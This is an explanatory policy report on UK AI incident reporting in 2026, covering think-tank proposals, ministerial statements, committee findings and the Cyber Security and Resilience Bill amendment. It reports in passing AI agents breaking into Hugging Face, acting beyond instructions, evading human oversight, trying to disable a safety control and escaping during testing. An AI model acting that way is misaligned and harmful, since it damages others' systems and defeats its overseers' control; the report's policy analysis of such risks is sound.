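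GovAI's brief recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which neither the EU nor California required. It would also extend reporting to near misses and to models in training, testing or internal use. Under that rule, what OpenAI's staff saw in late May could have been reportable before the break-in at Hugging Face, if someone at the company had recognised its importance. GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must keep and more reliable ways to trace agents, for cases like Hugging Face's, where the victim cannot tell whose agents are attacking it.

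GovAI suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage companies to be candid. These would give some legal protection to developers that report early and honestly. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and give authorities the power to demand more detail after a serious incident. GovAI would also make developers plan how to fix what went wrong, check that they had fixed it, and share the lessons with their competitors.

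## What have government and Parliament done since?

The government does not appear to have published a formal reply to CLTR's paper, and it had no obligation to, because ministers are expected to answer parliamentary committees but not think tanks. Policy on AI incidents moved slowly until autumn 2026. Ministers then started work on near misses and on how to respond to serious incidents, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, announced much of this work without mentioning CLTR. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents influenced this work more than CLTR's 2024 paper did.

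### The departments in charge

CLTR addressed its recommendations to DSIT, which no longer runs AI policy. In March 2026, Kanishka Narayan was answering questions about AI as a junior DSIT minister. By September, Narayan was Minister for Artificial Intelligence and attended Cabinet. The role included posts in both the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

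The Cabinet Office, which now houses AISI, is planning for AI incidents with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. A new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister and leads the wider programme on AI's benefits and risks.

The Cabinet Office is a sensible place to plan for emergencies, since a serious AI incident could affect several departments at once. It is less clear who would maintain a database of smaller failures. CLTR suggested giving that job to DSIT's central function, but Narayan did not mention the central function or CAIRF in the October statement.

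### Incidents in the government's own AI

CLTR's easiest recommendation was for the government to report incidents involving its own AI, perhaps through the ATRS. In February 2026 the government still had no complete list of the AI tools it was using. In a written answer, *Government Departments*, a DSIT minister acknowledged that departments were deploying more of these tools and that no single mandatory mechanism counted them all (Murray, 2026).

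Central departments must use the ATRS, and so must arm's-length bodies (public organisations that ministers do not run directly) that provide frontline services or deal with the public. No law requires this, but a team must commit to publishing an ATRS record before it can get government funding for a tool within the standard's scope.

This funding check is a good way to get records written, but it happens at the start of a tool's life, and most incidents happen later. A team that already has its funding has less reason to record that its tool has failed. Tools that need no new funding, such as a free chatbot, may never go through the check. Murray also did not list local councils among the bodies that must use the standard, though councils may buy the same software as central departments and have the same problems with it.

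Murray described no way of recording incidents in the ATRS, although the question was about enforcement, not failures. Without a new law, the government could also use the spending check to require teams to promise to report failures as well as publish a record.

### Gaps between regulators

CLTR also wanted DSIT to commission regulators and consult experts to find the most worrying gaps. The nearest equivalents came from Parliament. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* described the law on AI as patchy and confused. The committee found that many regulators dealt with some AI harms but no single body coordinated them. That reflects badly on DSIT's central function, which was supposed to provide this coordination.

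The committee's evidence also shows why reports of some harms would be hard to collect. The committee heard about AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. People often do not know that AI is being used on them. A prisoner may think a decision unfair without knowing that software contributed to it, so a public reporting form would be of little use. The prison service would have to look for the problem in its own data.

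Legal liability could make companies less willing to report. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. A small employer that bought a faulty monitoring tool might therefore face the legal risk of reporting it, while the developer held the information needed to explain what went wrong.

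### A team to respond

CLTR's remaining recommendation was for the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, and the government is now working on part of this. In the October statement, Narayan wrote that when agents act beyond their instructions, the government must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. The Cabinet Office warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving agents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

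Narayan called this work "first steps". The statement gave no budget, staff numbers or opening date for a response team and did not mention an incident database. The plans concern serious harm from AI agents, whereas CLTR wanted a team that could eventually collect all AI incident reports that UK regulators received.

The government has some incidents of its own to learn from. AISI disclosed several from its testing in 2026, and GovAI counts government evaluators among the few sources that have told the public about recent cases.

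### From an AI bill to a cyber bill

By December 2026 the government had not introduced an AI bill to carry out Labour's manifesto pledge, although CLTR had called for stronger legal powers in its September 2025 report on AI emergencies.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill became the main route to any new legal duty. It updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require providers of essential services to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents to a regulator. According to a Lords debate from July 2026 on the website Westminster Brief, the Bill adds three kinds of organisation:

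- data centres above a certain size
- "large load controllers", which manage significant flows of electricity to or from smart appliances
- large and medium managed service providers, which supply services such as remote IT support and have deep access to their customers' systems

In March 2026 an MP asked whether the Bill's reporting criteria could deal with new kinds of failure in AI systems that run critical infrastructure. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that regulated organisations would have to report any incident that met the threshold, whatever the cause, including failures of autonomous or adaptive machine learning systems within their networks.

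This is useful because a company could not avoid reporting a failure by arguing that nobody had hacked it. Suppose a load controller uses an AI agent to decide when thousands of electric cars should charge. The agent mistakenly starts charging them all at once, and part of the local grid fails. If the disruption is serious enough, the company would have to tell its regulator.

But the duty depends on the organisation and the effect on its systems, and AI is only one possible cause. The company that built the agent would not have to report just because its model had failed at a customer's site. Narayan also did not say in the answer whether the load controller would have to name the model in its report. Regulators would need that information to connect failures in different industries.

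The Bill would also require more companies to warn their customers. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that technology providers could have to notify them of significant cyber security incidents. A hospital might then hear about a problem directly from its supplier, but these notifications would not give the government a record of AI failures across the economy.

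### Parliament asks about reporting

Parliament started to press ministers on AI incident reporting after the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether Narayan thought them adequate. She also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, and requested a reply by 18 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026).

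In a statement on 12 October, Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill's rules to deal better with AI cyber risks and loss of control, which the Cabinet Office described as autonomous systems evading human oversight. Narayan gave three examples of what this might involve: identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that run across organisations, and understanding AI incidents well enough to share the lessons.

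The first of these would be a change from March, when the government relied on the threshold for reportable incidents. By October it was also considering near misses, which CLTR's executive summary had left out. If an energy company caught an agent trying to switch off a safety control and stopped it in time, for instance, the company's regulator could warn others that used the same agent. However, ministers had only promised to consider such rules, and they planned to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to follow them.

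The next day, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which monitors the new business and science department, heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would judge the protections proposed for the Bill against what it heard, including evidence on how companies report incidents.

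### The amendment of 19 October

The government tabled its amendment a week after Narayan's statement. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act) and a consultation with industry would follow. Much of what matters most to a reporting regime, such as which near misses count and how quickly companies must report them, could therefore depend on rules that ministers had not yet made.

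The government also proposed limits on sharing information abroad. Under the new commitments, it could share with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This group includes the home countries of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not China, whose developers produce many of the models that anyone can download and run.

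In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for the news site UnHerd, Smith (2026) argued that the amendment could reach beyond essential services to AI companies anywhere in the world. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the Bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to run tests, and penalise it if it refused.

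Such powers would let investigators get information from an unwilling developer, which CLTR's original proposal gave them no way to do. But a power to inspect does not oblige developers to report incidents. After a power cut, officials could ask the developer what its model had done. They might have no reason to ask about an agent that escaped during an internal test and did no visible damage, unless the later rules required the developer to report it.

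Smith had two main objections. One was that the clause gave ministers very broad discretion and came so late that Parliament would have little chance to examine it. This is a fair complaint. MPs did get another chance on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' changes, and the consultation should give companies a say. But MPs can usually only accept or reject secondary legislation, so they would have little control over the details.

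The other objection was that regulation could delay British access to the best models, which come from abroad and which defenders need to find security flaws. Smith cited GovAI research that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, against 11% in the EU. This suggests delays are possible, but the figures predate the amendment, so they cannot show what effect it would have. Having to file a short report after an incident would probably also give companies less reason to hold back a model than having to pass government tests before release.

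Enforcement could be difficult too. The UK cannot easily fine a company with no British office. It would have the most influence over developers that want to sell to British hospitals and utilities. A developer that puts its model online for anyone to download may not know that a British power company is using it.

The Bill had not become law by 28 November, when Business Quarter described it as still going through Parliament.

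### The case for mandatory reporting

The strongest official support for compulsory reporting came on 18 November, six days before the Commons debate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The committee, which has seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat members, made recommendations on all ten gaps. The government would normally have until mid-January 2027 to respond.

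The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. This does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or give AISI access to new models before release, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The MPs called for mandatory reporting, which went further than CLTR's 2024 paper.

Several of the other gaps would affect how well mandatory reporting worked. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK had not defined which harms and risks were acceptable. Without those definitions, it is hard to set a threshold for reports. Whistleblowers had too little protection. The government also lacked powers to restrict or halt the use of a model, so officials who received an alarming report might be able to do little more than ask the company to act.

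The MPs published their findings a month after the government tabled its amendment, but they still considered mandatory reporting and legal powers to access models to be missing. They may have thought the amendment too weak, or they may not have counted powers that were not yet law. They also warned that no single approach would be enough. Among other measures, they suggested a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm and a set of digital rights, with remedies for violations.

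### Harms that a cyber law would miss

The cyber route is quicker than starting again with an AI bill, because the UK already has regulators and reporting duties for essential services. It also suits some of the most dangerous incidents, in which agents break into or disrupt important systems. But it is a poor fit for much of what CLTR wanted DSIT to see. The examples below apply the rules as Narayan described them in March, before the amendment.

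| Example | Would anyone have to report it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent shuts down part of a hospital's network | Probably, if the disruption is serious enough | An essential service's own systems have failed |
| An engineer stops the agent just in time | Unclear | The government was still considering rules for near misses in October |
| Software wrongly stops people's benefits | Probably not | The computers are working normally but making bad decisions |
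| A model used for hiring discriminates against women | Probably not | The employer may not be regulated, and its network has not failed |
| A chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves | Probably not | Nothing has disrupted the company's systems |

The chatbot in the last example might run in a data centre that the Bill regulates. The data centre's operator would have to report a serious failure that took the chatbot offline. But it would have no reason to report a conversation that the chatbot completed without a technical fault, and it would probably not know what the chatbot had told the user.

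The government could cover these harms without waiting for an AI bill. Departments could report their own benefit errors through the ATRS, and existing regulators could ask employers about discrimination. But there is still no obvious regulator to receive reports about general-purpose chatbots, and the October amendment was designed for cyber security incidents.
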